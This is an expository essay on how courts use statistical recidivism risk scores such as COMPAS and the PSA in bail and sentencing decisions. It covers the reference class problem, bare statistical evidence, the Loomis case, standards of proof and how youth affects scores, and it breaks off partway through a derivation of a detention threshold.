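The score could mean that, of the people who shared this man's recorded facts, 30 in 100 had a new arrest. Read this way, it describes that group's rate. Anyone with access to the records can check it, and it stays true whatever the man goes on to do.

The figure could also express a degree of belief. Someone who knows certain facts about the man expects an arrest about as strongly as they would expect to draw a red ball from a bag of three red and seven white. Two people who know different things can hold different figures without either being wrong. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, gives the example of television weather forecasters, who announce different chances of rain for the same day.

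The probability could also describe the man himself, as "this coin is weighted" describes a coin. He would then have a tendency toward arrest that existed before anyone kept records, and a tool would measure that tendency well or badly.

In *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, Imrey and Dawid (2015) trace much of the confusion in this field to phrases like "her risk", which assign to an offender a figure that came from data on other people. They distinguish an *individualized* risk, the rate among people who match the offender on a list of facts, from an *individual* risk, a tendency specific to one person. Risk assessment instruments produce only individualized risks.

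Researchers couldn't learn whether everyone in a group has the same risk by collecting more of the usual data, as an example from Imrey and Dawid shows. In one hypothetical population, everybody has a 60% chance of reoffending. In the other, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the remaining 40% never will. If researchers follow two people chosen at random from either population, there is a 36% chance that both reoffend, a 48% chance that exactly one does, and a 16% chance that neither does. The two populations would still have matching probabilities if researchers followed thousands of people, because each person supplies only one outcome.

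To tell the populations apart, researchers would have to observe the same people over many comparable periods and see whether each person's results repeated. Doctors can do this with migraines or epileptic seizures, but a court can't release the same person several times under comparable conditions and count the outcomes.

The difference would matter to a judge because, in the mixed population, a further fact about the man would settle the question, even if no tool records it. A judge who keeps looking for such a fact in the uniform population will find only noise. A score of 60% could come from either population. Dawid concludes that one person's risk makes sense only relative to a stated set of facts about that person, and that it changes when the set changes.

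### One man, several rates

Everyone belongs to many groups with different rates, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which group's rate to use the reference class problem. For example, a man on probation in New York for drunk driving might have a COMPAS score in decile 8. In the New York study, the rearrest rate was 34% for everyone on probation, 15.9% for people convicted under the traffic laws and 42.6% for people in decile 8. He belongs to all three groups, so a report on him could truthfully cite any of these rates.

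Using the narrowest group available helps, up to a point. Imrey and Dawid reproduce results for 608 violent offenders whom researchers had scored on the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), a tool for predicting further violence. Overall, 31.6% committed another violent act, but the rate was 8% (6 of 71) in the second-lowest of the tool's nine categories and 76% (22 of 29) in the second-highest. The overall rate would be badly misleading for someone in either category.

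The highest category contained only nine people. All of them were violent again, but it would be rash to conclude that the next person in that category is certain to be. Matching on more facts about a man, such as his job, town or family, shrinks the group further, until it contains only him and there is no outcome to count. Someone has to decide which facts to match on and where to stop. With a tool like COMPAS or the PSA, the developers decided this before the defendant came to court.

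In the federal case *United States v. Shonubi*, which Jorgensen discusses in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, judges resisted using group statistics as evidence about one person. Charles Shonubi had smuggled heroin into the United States on eight trips, but the authorities had weighed only the heroin they found on him. The trial court multiplied that amount by eight, and the appeals court sent the case back. Prosecutors then offered statistics on the average amounts seized from couriers at the same airport. The appeals court rejected these too, because they concerned "drug trafficking generally and not … Shonubi specifically". Shonubi was a Nigerian courier who flew into Kennedy airport, but he also worked as a toll collector. Nobody proposed using the average for smugglers with that job, but a judge who accepted the method would still have had to choose which group's average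 to use.

### The dispute over error margins

Courts use tools built from group data to make "life-and-death decisions about individuals", as Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) wrote in *Authors' reply*. They were answering critics of a recent paper in which they had tried to calculate how precise a score is for one person.

In the middle category of the VRAG, 41 of 116 people (35%) were violent again. A different sample of 116 would have given a somewhat different rate, so statisticians calculate a 95% confidence interval, using a method whose intervals contain the true rate for 95% of samples. Here the interval ran from 27% to 44%. To get a margin for an individual, Hart and colleagues replaced 116 with 1 in the same formula, which widened the interval to 3% to 91%. They concluded that margins this wide made scores for individuals virtually meaningless.

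Imrey and Dawid show what the substitution involves by keeping the reoffending rate at 13% and changing the size of the sample:

| People in the sample | Reoffenders needed for a rate of 13% | 95% interval from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 13,000 | 12.8% to 13.2% |
| 107 | 14 | 8% to 21% |
| 50 | 6.5 | 6% to 25% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3% to 44% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0% to 84% |

The row for 107 people comes from real data on the Static-99. The last three rows describe impossible results, because they require a fraction of a person, such as 0.13, to reoffend. The formula also relies on an approximation that fails in tiny samples. Suppose a man's true risk is 20% and researchers observe him once. If he doesn't reoffend, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 79%, which contains 20%. If he does, it gives 21% to 100%, which doesn't. The supposed 95% interval contains his true risk only 80% of the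 time. Even a formula that worked for one person would still describe the group's rate, because changing the sample size doesn't change what the data are about.

The Royal Statistical Society's *Algorithms in the Justice System* (2018) locates the mistake in an example that Hart and colleagues used. A dealer draws a card from a full deck, and the player loses if it is a diamond, so the player wins 75% of the time. Hart and colleagues gave an interval of 74% to 76% for 10,000 deals, 66% to 82% for 100 deals, and 12% to 99% for a single deal. But the chance of winning a single deal is exactly 75%, which anyone can work out from the deck. The player just doesn't know which card will come up. The Society's statisticians argue that Hart and colleagues confused this uncertainty about an event with uncertainty about its probability. The probability already expresses how uncertain the event is, so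 it needs no extra margin for that uncertainty.

A margin of error is appropriate when a probability is estimated from limited data, as toolmakers' estimates always are. Hart and colleagues therefore had a point about small samples, and their intervals for groups were valid. They found that the VRAG's nine categories supported only three clearly distinct levels of risk. Imrey and Dawid sharpened the estimates by using the steady rise in violence from one category to the next. They got five levels, and the interval for the middle category narrowed to between 27% and 35%. More data would narrow it further. Hart and Cooke later reported wide margins for a tool built on 90 men convicted of sexual offenses, only 16 of whom had a further incident, and samples that small will give wide margins whatever the method.

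The critics were right about the statistics. The 3% to 91% interval measures nothing, and a demand for tight margins around each person's own tendency would rule out a psychiatrist's opinion as well as the VRAG, because nobody has the data to meet it. The remaining worry is that people with the same score may differ in ways the tool doesn't record, by an amount that can't be determined from the data.

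The Royal Statistical Society also points out that insurers have used group rates profitably for centuries. But an insurer only needs to be right on average, because money from the drivers it overcharges covers the ones it undercharges. A court's correct decisions about other people do not compensate a man who spends months in jail when he would have stayed out of trouble. This is a moral objection, so more precise statistics would not resolve it.

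### The Prisoner case

Philosophers of law have tried to explain the objection to treating a group's rate as evidence about one person, mostly through an invented case. One hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when ninety-nine of them attack a guard together and one refuses to join in. Security footage shows that one man refused but not which one. Prosecutors charge one of the hundred. The probability that he is guilty is 99%, but the only evidence against him is that he was in the yard.

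Most people who consider the case think a court shouldn't convict him. Yet many of them would accept an identification of him by an eyewitness who is right 95% of the time. If so, their objection can't be that 99% is too low.

Lawyers and philosophers call the count of attackers *bare statistical evidence*, because it bears on the man only through the rate in a group he belongs to. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, extend the objection from convictions to risk scores. Their argument comes to this:

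1. A court may impose a judgment on a person only if it has individualized evidence, meaning evidence suitably connected to that person.
2. Bare statistical evidence lacks that connection, however high the probability.
3. A recidivism score is bare statistical evidence.
4. A court therefore may not impose a judgment, such as a harsher sentence, on the strength of a score alone.

Schmidt and colleagues compare three proposals for what "suitably connected" means. Judith Jarvis Thomson's is causal. A witness testifies because he saw the prisoner strike the guard, but a particular prisoner's attack does not explain why prosecutors can say "99 out of 100" about him. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher ask whether the evidence would have been different if the man had been innocent. The witness would probably not have named him, but the count would only have fallen from 99 attackers to 98,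 which would hardly have changed the case against him.

Schmidt and colleagues prefer a proposal by Martin Smith, who asks whether an error would need explaining. If a video shows the prisoner hitting the guard and he turns out to be innocent, something must have gone wrong, such as someone tampering with the recording. If the evidence is only that 99 of 100 prisoners took part, and he turns out to be the one who refused, nothing has gone wrong, because one of them had to be that man. This test has the advantage that a court can apply it before it knows the truth. Under the other two tests, testimony from an honest but mistaken witness doesn't count as individualized, and a jury can't know in advance whether the witness is mistaken.

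A COMPAS score fails Smith's test. If someone rated high risk never reoffends, nobody needs to look for a fault in the software, because many people with that rating don't reoffend.

Jorgensen defends the demand for individual treatment on different grounds, as a claim to a fair share of the burdens of living under law. It must be more than a demand for tailored decisions, because a tool with enough data can tailor a decision more finely than a table of standard sentences can. On Jorgensen's view, the wrongdoing of some people doesn't justify imposing extra burdens on others who resemble them. Jorgensen would let courts use statistical predictions only if people can find out which facts count against them and can deliberately avoid them, and if any burdens they can't avoid are fairly shared or bring those same people a greater benefit.

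The 21-year-old accused of stealing a car shows how this would work. The PSA's scoring rules are public, and he could perhaps have avoided missing court last year, but he could do nothing about the two points he gets for being under 23. Jorgensen concludes that the fairness requirement rules out the most common uses of prediction tools in bail decisions.

### What the court decided in Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court heard a version of this argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offenses. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

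Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high on all three of its risk scales, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report cautioned that the scores weren't meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor cited them as factors in the sentence anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history, his record under supervision and the risk tools. The two sentences totaled six years in confinement and five under supervision.

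Loomis appealed partly on the ground that the judge had sentenced him on group data and so denied him an individualized sentence. His expert witness compared COMPAS to car insurance, which sorts drivers into groups, and testified that the judge couldn't know whether the comparison population came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The two sides also disagreed about how the tool used sex. Loomis contended that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that the corrections department only compared men with other men. The maker treated the method as a trade secret, so the court couldn't settle the point and didn't know exactly which group the rate described.

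The justices largely agreed with Loomis about what kind of evidence a COMPAS score is. They wrote that the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not "a particular high-risk individual". They quoted the corrections department's explanation that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even if that person has never committed a violent offense. They said that if a score were the determinative factor in a sentence, it would raise a constitutional question about whether the defendant had received an individualized sentence.

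They nevertheless upheld the sentence, and no justice dissented. They held that a judge may consider a score together with other factors because it adds to the information the judge uses to reach an individualized sentence. The judge may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or treat it as the determinative factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and future reports must carry written warnings. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that a court may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it.

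The court comes close to the philosophers' conclusion that a score alone is not enough, but it rejects Loomis's stronger claim that scores have no place in sentencing. It doesn't explain how a figure that can't identify a high-risk individual helps to individualize a sentence. One possible answer is to treat the probability as a degree of belief. A judge who learns that people with similar records were often rearrested has some reason to expect that this defendant will be too, even if the judge hasn't discovered any tendency in him.

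The justices didn't have to decide this, because the trial judge had said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. They concluded that the score had received "little or no weight". *Loomis* is therefore weak authority in cases where a score did change the sentence.

### Objections to the argument

Evidence about a group is hard to separate clearly from evidence about a person, though the second premise assumes it can be. An eyewitness is worth hearing only because people who say they saw something usually did. A judge who looks at a defendant's age, unemployment and drug use and expects him to miss court is also generalizing from other defendants, using an untested rule. Imrey and Dawid make a similar point about tools that place people in the wrong risk category. They argue that clinical judgments vary too, and that a tool's explicit numbers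 at least let researchers measure the problem.

Smith's test allows generalizing, so eyewitness testimony can pass it. The test works less well for forecasts. Schmidt and colleagues' example of an individualized forecast is a mother who reports that her son has for years been taking harder drugs and getting into more trouble with the law. If he then stopped offending, they argue, there would have to be an explanation, such as a religious conversion or a stable relationship. But people with bad records stop fairly often. Even in COMPAS's highest decile in New York, more than a third had no new arrest within two years. The mother's forecast may seem less statistical only because she leaves the generalization unstated. Schmidt and colleagues accept that an individualized forecast may still be unreliable.

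The third premise can't rest on the fact that a computer produced the number. Schmidt and colleagues contrast COMPAS with TrueAllele, software that calculates how likely it is that a suspect left a DNA trace. They describe the California case of Martell Chubbs, who became a suspect through a "cold hit" in a DNA search rather than through other evidence. They argue that a probability like TrueAllele's can count as individualized evidence under Smith's test, because a very strong match to someone who didn't leave the trace would need explaining. The objection therefore doesn't apply to all software, but they still class recidivism scores as bare statistics.

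Others dispute the first premise by asking what courts are for. If the aim is to reach true verdicts, convicting all hundred prisoners gets 99 verdicts right, while acquitting them all gets only one right. A court that relied on eyewitnesses who are right 95% of the time would make about five mistakes in a hundred cases. On this view, evidence can track the truth across many cases even if it wouldn't have changed in the one case where it was wrong.

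The usual reply is that the number of attackers does not help distinguish the innocent prisoner from the guilty ones. That also depends on the comparison group. If the suspects had originally included 9,900 people in the nearby town, checking who was in the yard would have cleared all of them and wrongly implicated only one person.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher defend the first premise on more practical grounds. A prisoner who knows that the court will convict everyone in the yard has no legal reason to stay out of the attack. Schmidt and colleagues apply this to sentencing, arguing that someone who expects a high-risk rating whatever he does has less reason to change. How much this matters depends on the tool, since a score that drops when people keep their court dates gives them a reason to turn up.

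The appeal to accuracy also supports relying on risk scores less strongly than it supports the prosecutor's case in the Prisoner example. Scores distinguish between people, which the count of attackers doesn't, but the probabilities are far lower. A court that treated everyone labeled high risk in the New York figures as a future offender would be wrong almost half the time. Someone who would convict all hundred prisoners for the sake of accuracy could therefore still refuse to treat a "high" label as decisive.

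The last objection is that what philosophers say about the Prisoner case, even if correct, doesn't apply to forecasts. A witness or a clearer video could have shown whether the prisoner attacked the guard, but nobody can have witnessed next year's arrest. A rate among similar people is at least the right kind of answer when a court has to estimate how likely that arrest is, though not when it has to decide whether this man attacked the guard. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that common-law courts restrict evidence less at sentencing than at trial. They reply that a harsher sentence still harms one person, who may be very unlikely to reoffend despite resembling people who did.

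Some philosophers object to the forecast itself. In passages Jorgensen quotes, Ronald Dworkin holds that detaining someone because of a prediction, however accurate, denies them equal respect. Antony Duff argues, also in passages Jorgensen quotes, that the state must presume people harmless until their own crimes show otherwise. Duff's presumption would protect a first-time defendant more than someone with Loomis's record. It would also apply to predictions that use no statistics, such as a mother's warning about her son.

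## What the law asks that a prediction does not answer

A judge who accepts a group's rate as good evidence about one defendant still has to connect it to a legal question, and few legal questions depend only on the likelihood of a new arrest. At a bail hearing, the judge has to consider whether some arrangement short of jail would keep people safe. At sentencing, the judge also has to consider how much punishment the crime deserves.

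### The federal bail statute, element by element

Under the U.S. Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024), a federal judge must release a defendant before trial on a promise to return, unless this won't reasonably assure that the defendant comes to court or would endanger someone. If a promise isn't enough, the judge must choose the least restrictive conditions that would be enough, such as a curfew, addiction treatment, or an order to stay away from the alleged victim. The judge orders detention only after finding that no combination of conditions will reasonably assure both the defendant's appearance and other people's safety. Clear and convincing evidence must support the facts behind a finding about safety.

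In federal court, prosecutors can ask for a detention hearing in listed types of case, such as a crime of violence, a major drug charge or a felony involving a gun, or if there is a serious risk that the defendant will flee or interfere with witnesses. A high score isn't a ground for a hearing. If the 21-year-old accused of stealing a car were in federal court, he would probably fall outside the list, whatever his score for new arrest. When a defendant faces a drug charge that carries ten years or more, the judge must start from the presumption that no release conditions will be enough, even if a tool gives the lowest possible score.

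When there is a hearing, the judge's question and a typical pretrial score differ in several ways:

| Element | What the judge has to decide | What the score provides |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Whether release would endanger other people, or the defendant would fail to appear | How often similar people had any new arrest or missed any court date |
| Seriousness | The nature and seriousness of the danger | Usually nothing, since a minor arrest counts as much as a grave one |
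| Period | The time until trial | The time until the case ends, or a fixed period such as six months |
| Conditions | Whether any available condition would be enough | What happened under whatever conditions earlier defendants had |
| Reasons | Written findings of fact and a written explanation | A number, sometimes with the facts that earned points |

Mayson's *Dangerous Defendants*, a 2018 article on bail reform, reports that defendants in the top bracket of the federal courts' own tool had a 10% chance of being rearrested for any type of crime before trial. A judge can't turn that figure into a finding about safety without knowing what the arrests were for. If most were for drug possession, the danger to other people was far below 10%. The violence flag in the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is closer to the legal question. Mayson reports that people it flagged had about an 8% chance of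 being arrested for a new violent crime within six months. But the flag doesn't show how serious the violence was or whom it threatened.

Predicting missed court dates raises a similar problem. Federal prosecutors who want a detention hearing because of flight must point to a serious risk that the defendant will flee. But a defendant who oversleeps can count as missing court, just like one who leaves the country, so a high score may mostly reflect the chance of oversleeping.

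Better records of arrests and missed court dates would narrow those differences, but a score still wouldn't show which release conditions a defendant needs. A tool's rates come from people released under a mixture of arrangements, some with close supervision and some with none, while the judge has to compare what this defendant would do under each available arrangement. A lift to court would probably be enough for a man who missed his last date because his bus didn't come, but not for one who had left the state. The judge can learn why a defendant missed a date by asking, but can't learn it from the score.

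A defendant facing detention also has procedural rights that affect what counts as a good reason to detain him. He can have a lawyer, testify, call witnesses and cross-examine the other side's. He can dispute whether a conviction in the record is his, but he has little means of challenging the weight the tool's developer gave it. A judge who gives "his score is 5" as the reason for detention hasn't explained why a curfew wouldn't work.

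Some differences between the statute and the PSA are not flaws in the score. The statute directs judges to consider a defendant's criminal history, his record of coming to court and whether he was already on release for another offense, and the PSA uses much of the same information. The statute also directs judges to consider family ties, employment, health, length of residence and the weight of the evidence, none of which is among the PSA's nine factors.

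### How risky, and how sure

"Clear and convincing" describes how sure the judge must be, not how great the danger is. In *Addington v. Texas*, Chief Justice Burger (1979) explained for the US Supreme Court that a standard of proof sets how confident a decision-maker should be in a factual conclusion. He described three levels. In an ordinary lawsuit over money, the claim only has to be more likely true than false. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Clear and convincing evidence falls between them, for cases where something more important than money is at stake.

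The federal statute doesn't set a minimum probability of violent crime for detaining someone before trial, and how high one should be is disputed. For illustration, suppose that a court may detain people only if they have at least a 15% chance of committing a violent crime before trial, and that no release conditions would reduce that chance.

In one case, the county has followed thousands of released defendants with the same record as the man in court, and 20% of them committed a violent crime. Nobody questions the study or the man's record, and the court is fully convinced that his risk is 20%.

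In another case, prosecutors say the defendant told a cellmate he would attack his former partner. Both sides agree that the defendant's risk is 80% if he made the threat and 5% if he didn't. The only evidence of the threat is the cellmate's word, and the judge thinks the cellmate is as likely to be lying as telling the truth. The judge is therefore 50% sure that the risk is 80% rather than 5%.

| | Convinced of a 20% risk | Half convinced of an 80% risk |
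|---|---|---|
| Overall chance of violence, given everything the judge knows | 20% | 42.5% |
| Clear and convincing proof of at least a 15% risk? | Yes | No |
| Clear and convincing proof of at least a 50% risk? | No | No |

The 42.5% is the average of 80% and 5%. With a threshold of 15%, the court detains the first man and releases the second, who, as far as anyone can tell, is more than twice as likely to be violent. Someone who cares only about preventing violence will find this perverse. The usual defense is that the state shouldn't jail a man over a threat it can't prove he made, and if the cellmate lied, the second man's true risk is 5%. Burger makes a related point about committing people to mental hospitals: the individual has much more to lose from a mistake than the state does, so the two shouldn't share the risk of error equally.

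Four out of five people like the first man would have harmed nobody, yet a court that detains them all has not misjudged the evidence. A high standard of proof therefore gives people little protection if the law requires only a low risk. In *Delineating Sexual Dangerousness*, Vars (2012) asks whether a 1% chance of a future crime could be clear and convincing evidence of dangerousness, and argues that courts must decide the standard of proof and the definition of "dangerous" together.

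Scores make this problem more pressing because they are unusually easy to prove. A defendant's age and past convictions are rarely in doubt, so prosecutors can establish a modest risk very convincingly if the tool has been tested locally. If nobody has checked the tool's calibration, the court may face both a modest risk and serious doubt about the figure.

Some lawyers instead apply the standard to the harm itself. On that reading, clear and convincing evidence of danger means that the person will very probably hurt someone, so a 20% risk could never be enough. The dispute arose in the Washington Supreme Court's *In re Det. of Brooks* (2001), which concerned a state law for confining "sexually violent predators" after their prison sentences. That law specifies both the level of proof and the level of risk. The jury must be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that the person is "likely" to reoffend,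 which means more probably than not.

Scott Brooks, who had four convictions for sexual crimes, argued that this combination was too weak. He estimated that, because predictions of sexual reoffending were so inaccurate, the law could confine someone whose real chance of reoffending was only 25%. The justices rejected his constitutional challenge because the US Supreme Court had upheld a matching Kansas law. A separate opinion in *In re the Detention of Brooks* objected that proof of *likely* harm was a lower requirement than that of the Texas law in *Addington*, which had required proof that a person *would* do harm. The court later overruled *Brooks* on other grounds, but Washington has kept the two-part formula. In December 2025, *In Re The Detention Of John Brewer* (Lee, 2025) still considered whether the evidence proved beyond a reasonable doubt that a man was "likely" to reoffend.

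Burger had doubted that a state could ever prove dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt. He reasoned that a criminal jury decides whether someone did a particular act, while psychiatrists interpret a patient's behavior and often can't be certain. Washington's formula partly avoids this difficulty, because a jury might be sure that a man is more likely than not to do something even though nobody can be sure that he will.

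The same evidence, including the same risk score, can also lead to opposite results at different stages of a case. Before trial, a federal judge who isn't convinced either way about a defendant's danger to others must usually release him. After a guilty verdict that may lead to prison, the judge must usually detain him until sentencing unless clear and convincing evidence shows that he is not likely to flee or endanger anyone.

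### High risk and no effect

A risk score estimates what will happen, but a judge choosing conditions of release needs to know what difference each condition would make. Suppose a court is considering money bail for two groups of 100 people. Assume that bail makes nobody more likely to miss court and that everyone can afford the amount, since federal law forbids a financial condition that keeps someone in jail.

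| | 100 people with high scores | 100 people with lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss court with or without bail | 30 | 2 |
| Would miss court only without bail | 10 | 13 |
| Would attend with or without bail | 60 | 85 |
| **Risk of missing court without bail** | **40%** | **15%** |
| **People who attend because of bail** | **10** | **13** |

The high scorers are much more likely to miss court, but bail gets fewer of them to attend than it does low scorers. Most of the high scorers who miss court would miss it with or without bail, perhaps because they have no transport or stable address. A judge who reserved bail for high scorers would impose it on 90 people whose attendance it didn't change.

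A tool that predicts missed court dates can't distinguish the people in the first row from those in the second, because everyone in both rows does the same thing without bail. No one can observe the same defendant both with and without bail before the same hearing, so researchers have to compare similar groups, ideally formed at random. Even then, they learn only how many people a condition affects, not which ones. Danser and colleagues used their trial in Dane County to estimate how many defendants bail affects at all.

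A federal judge can order detention only after concluding that lighter measures would fail, and a risk score is a poor guide to that. It is a better guide to what detention would achieve. Someone in jail can't skip court or rob a shop, so the more likely a person is to do so if released, the more detention prevents while it lasts.

### What else counts at sentencing

Legal systems give several purposes for sentencing a person convicted of a crime, and many combine them. A sentence may punish offenders as they deserve, discourage them and others from committing crimes, reform them, or protect the public by keeping them locked up, which lawyers call incapacitation. A risk score is directly relevant to incapacitation. It may also help a judge decide who needs a treatment program, though a high-risk person may not respond to one. It does not measure how badly someone behaved.

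Suppose two people commit a burglary together, play equal parts and differ only in their risk of reoffending. A judge concerned only with what offenders deserve would give them the same sentence, while a judge concerned only with incapacitation might send the higher-risk one to prison and the other home. The judges would still disagree if they had accurate risk scores, because they disagree about the purpose of the sentence.

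A long criminal record raises a person's predicted risk, and many judges also think it makes the person more blameworthy, so a score that depends mostly on past convictions will often match a judge's view of what someone deserves. The two differ when a fact makes someone more likely to offend but less blameworthy.

### Youth raises the score and lowers the blame

Youth is the clearest example of a trait that makes people less blameworthy but also more likely to commit crimes, because young people tend to be impulsive and easily influenced by friends. The US Supreme Court barred the death penalty for people who committed their crimes before 18 in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), and barred mandatory life sentences without parole for them in *Miller v. Alabama* (2012). It reasoned that juveniles are less culpable and more capable of reform. Many states are also more lenient toward people in their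 late teens or early twenties.

Courts have never settled which effect should prevail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (Stevenson and Slobogin, 2018) cites a review of about 60 studies of age and sentence length. Older offenders got longer sentences in 40% of the studies, and younger offenders did in 57%.

Stevenson and Slobogin wanted to know how much age contributes to COMPAS's violence score, whose formula is secret. They used the scores of 4,020 people whom courts in Broward County, Florida, had processed before trial in 2013 and 2014. They then measured how much of the variation in scores they could account for from different sets of facts:

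| Facts used | Share of the variation in violence scores |
|---|---|
| Age alone | 57% |
| Current charge, juvenile record, earlier arrests and earlier imprisonment | About 20% |
| Sex and race | 10% |
| Age and number of earlier arrests | 68% |
| All of these facts | 72% |

On average, 18-year-olds had violence scores twice as high as 40-year-olds. Some of this gap may be indirect, because young people are less likely to have jobs and the formula includes a scale for work and education. Age mattered less for the general reoffending score, accounting for 27% of the variation.

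Public scoring rules show the same tendency. Stevenson and Slobogin found in 2017 that Virginia's sentencing worksheet for fraud and larceny gave an 18-year-old 21 more points than an otherwise identical 50-year-old, while three or more adult felony convictions added only 15.

Stevenson and Slobogin's main example compares two invented defendants. James, 18, is charged with possessing marijuana. He has a similar charge pending and has missed court once. Carl, 40, is charged with aggravated assault. He has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine, and has spent two years in prison. Stevenson and Slobogin think it "very possible" that both would get the same COMPAS violence score, James mainly because of his age and Carl because of what he has done.

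A judge who wants to prevent violence could reasonably treat the two scores alike. But the judge might also read "high risk of violence" as a judgment of James's character and conclude that he deserves a harsher sentence. His youth would then count as a reason for more blame, a position nobody defends. The judge might even believe that the sentence already makes allowance for his age, without realizing that his age produced the high-risk label.

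Stevenson and Slobogin compare this to *Huckaby v. Florida* (1977). The trial judge accepted that Huckaby's serious mental illness reduced his blame for a murder, but sentenced him to death partly because of the gruesome way he carried it out. The Florida Supreme Court reversed the sentence because the gruesomeness was itself a result of the illness. Mental illness, addiction and poor schooling could all similarly reduce a person's blame while raising their risk score, and COMPAS's general scale draws on the last two.

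There is strong evidence, at least for Broward County, that age drives the score, but weaker evidence that judges mistake risk for bad character. Stevenson and Slobogin rely on court opinions that mention dangerousness and character together, and they didn't test how judges respond to a score. Judges know how old a defendant is, but they may miss how much his age contributed to the score. A PSA report makes that contribution easier to see than a COMPAS decile does.

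### Whether tools change what judges think sentencing is for

Pruss (2021), in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, argues that prediction tools can change a judge's idea of what a sentence should achieve, which is a separate problem from misreading a score like James's. She uses *domain distortion* to mean that a method affects which concepts and aims people take for granted in the field where they use it. In her view, removing every racial bias from a tool wouldn't prevent this.

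Pruss argues that using risk tools to make sentencing consistent assumes that legal formalism is right. Formalists believe that a rule has one correct meaning, which a judge can find and apply to the facts. Their critics, the legal realists, reply that judges inevitably use their own sense of the situation, and many think they should. A risk tool, by contrast, gives the same result whenever it receives the same inputs, even if the world has changed since its developers built it.

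This applies well to a rule that converts scores directly into sentences, but less well to a judge who treats a score as one fact among many. A thermometer also gives consistent readings, and a doctor who uses one can still choose between treatments. Pruss accepts that much depends on how strongly scores influence judges' decisions in practice.

Her other argument is about how courts separate deciding guilt from choosing a punishment. For instance, judges instruct juries not to think about the sentence when they decide on a verdict. A recidivism score brings predictions of future guilt into the punishment for a present crime. Tools like COMPAS also use facts about education, money and family that have no bearing on what a person deserves. Pruss argues that using those facts makes sense only if the purpose of a sentence is to control crime. A court that adopts the tool may therefore accept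 that purpose without deciding to.

She contrasts this with the federal sentencing guidelines that Congress initiated in 1984, which use a grid of 258 boxes. The guidelines were rigid, and Pruss thinks they had bad results, but the commission that wrote them had to consider whether punishment should reflect what offenders deserve or control crime. It assumed that giving offenders what they deserve would also help control crime. The commission allowed criminal history to affect a sentence but excluded characteristics such as age, even where they predicted reoffending. Stevenson and Slobogin report that by 2016 the guidelines let judges consider age in unusual cases.

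Pruss concedes that judges considered the risk of reoffending long before these tools existed, often with advice from clinicians, so the tools may only have made an old practice more visible. A judge who consults a score for one purpose of sentencing can also still consider the others. A weaker version of her argument seems easier to defend. If a report gives a precise number for risk and nothing comparable for blame, a judge may pay more attention to risk. Researchers could test this, but Pruss doesn't, and the experiment by Rodriguez and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it. Their participants rarely mentioned the percentage they had seen, though they were deciding about bail rather than a sentence.

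### The case for an explicit estimate

Defenders of risk scores can accept most of these points and still argue that courts are better off with the scores. The federal bail statute already requires a prediction, because a judge cannot decide whether a curfew will keep people safe without predicting what the defendant will do. A judge who declines to predict still has to release or detain the defendant, and either choice relies on an assumption about what would happen if he were released. Without the score, the judge has to make the same decision with less information.

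Without a score, judges often rely on their own unstated estimates of risk. Mayson notes that courts mostly assessed risk subjectively before these tools spread. Judges' written reasons may not reveal how they did it. Pruss describes an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn (2016) in which US federal judges decided invented cases. The defendant's legally irrelevant likability predicted their decisions better than the case law did, yet their written reasons mentioned only legal principles. A score won't remove such influences, but a defense lawyer or an appeals court can compare the decision with it.

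It's also unfair to expect a score to settle the whole legal question when no other single piece of evidence does. A neighbor's testimony that the defendant drinks heavily doesn't establish what crime he might commit, how serious it would be or whether treatment would prevent it. Judges are used to combining partial evidence, and a score can be part of it.

In 1970, critics of preventive detention such as Laurence Tribe argued that nobody could predict crime with any confidence, so there was little point in asking how much risk was enough. Mayson argues that explicit estimates make it possible to write a precise legal standard, and also make it necessary, because every tool needs a cutoff for "high risk". A judge who cites an 8% chance of a violent arrest, instead of calling the defendant "dangerous" without saying what that means, has to justify detaining someone who will probably not be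 arrested for violence.

This is a good argument for showing judges probabilities, but a weaker one for showing them labels or bare point totals, which hide the figure that is supposed to keep judges disciplined. It also applies only to what the tool measures. A judge who writes down the 8% still has to explain why an order to surrender a gun or stay away from a victim wouldn't be enough, which requires knowing who is in danger and why.

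## How much risk is enough, and who sets the threshold

A judge may accept that a defendant has an 8% chance of being arrested for a violent crime before trial, and that no release condition would lower it. Someone still has to decide whether 8% is enough to jail him. That depends on how bad it is to jail a person who would have stayed out of trouble, compared with releasing a person who goes on to hurt someone.

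### Working out a threshold

Economists and statisticians turn that comparison into a formula. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant will offend if released, C1 the cost of detaining someone harmless, and C2 the cost of releasing someone who offends. Detaining the defendant is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of detention is (1 − *p*) × C1. Releasing him is a mistake with probability *p*, so the expected cost of release is *p* × C2. Detention has the lower expected cost when *p* × C2 is greater than (1 − *p*) × C1, which rearranges to:

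*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

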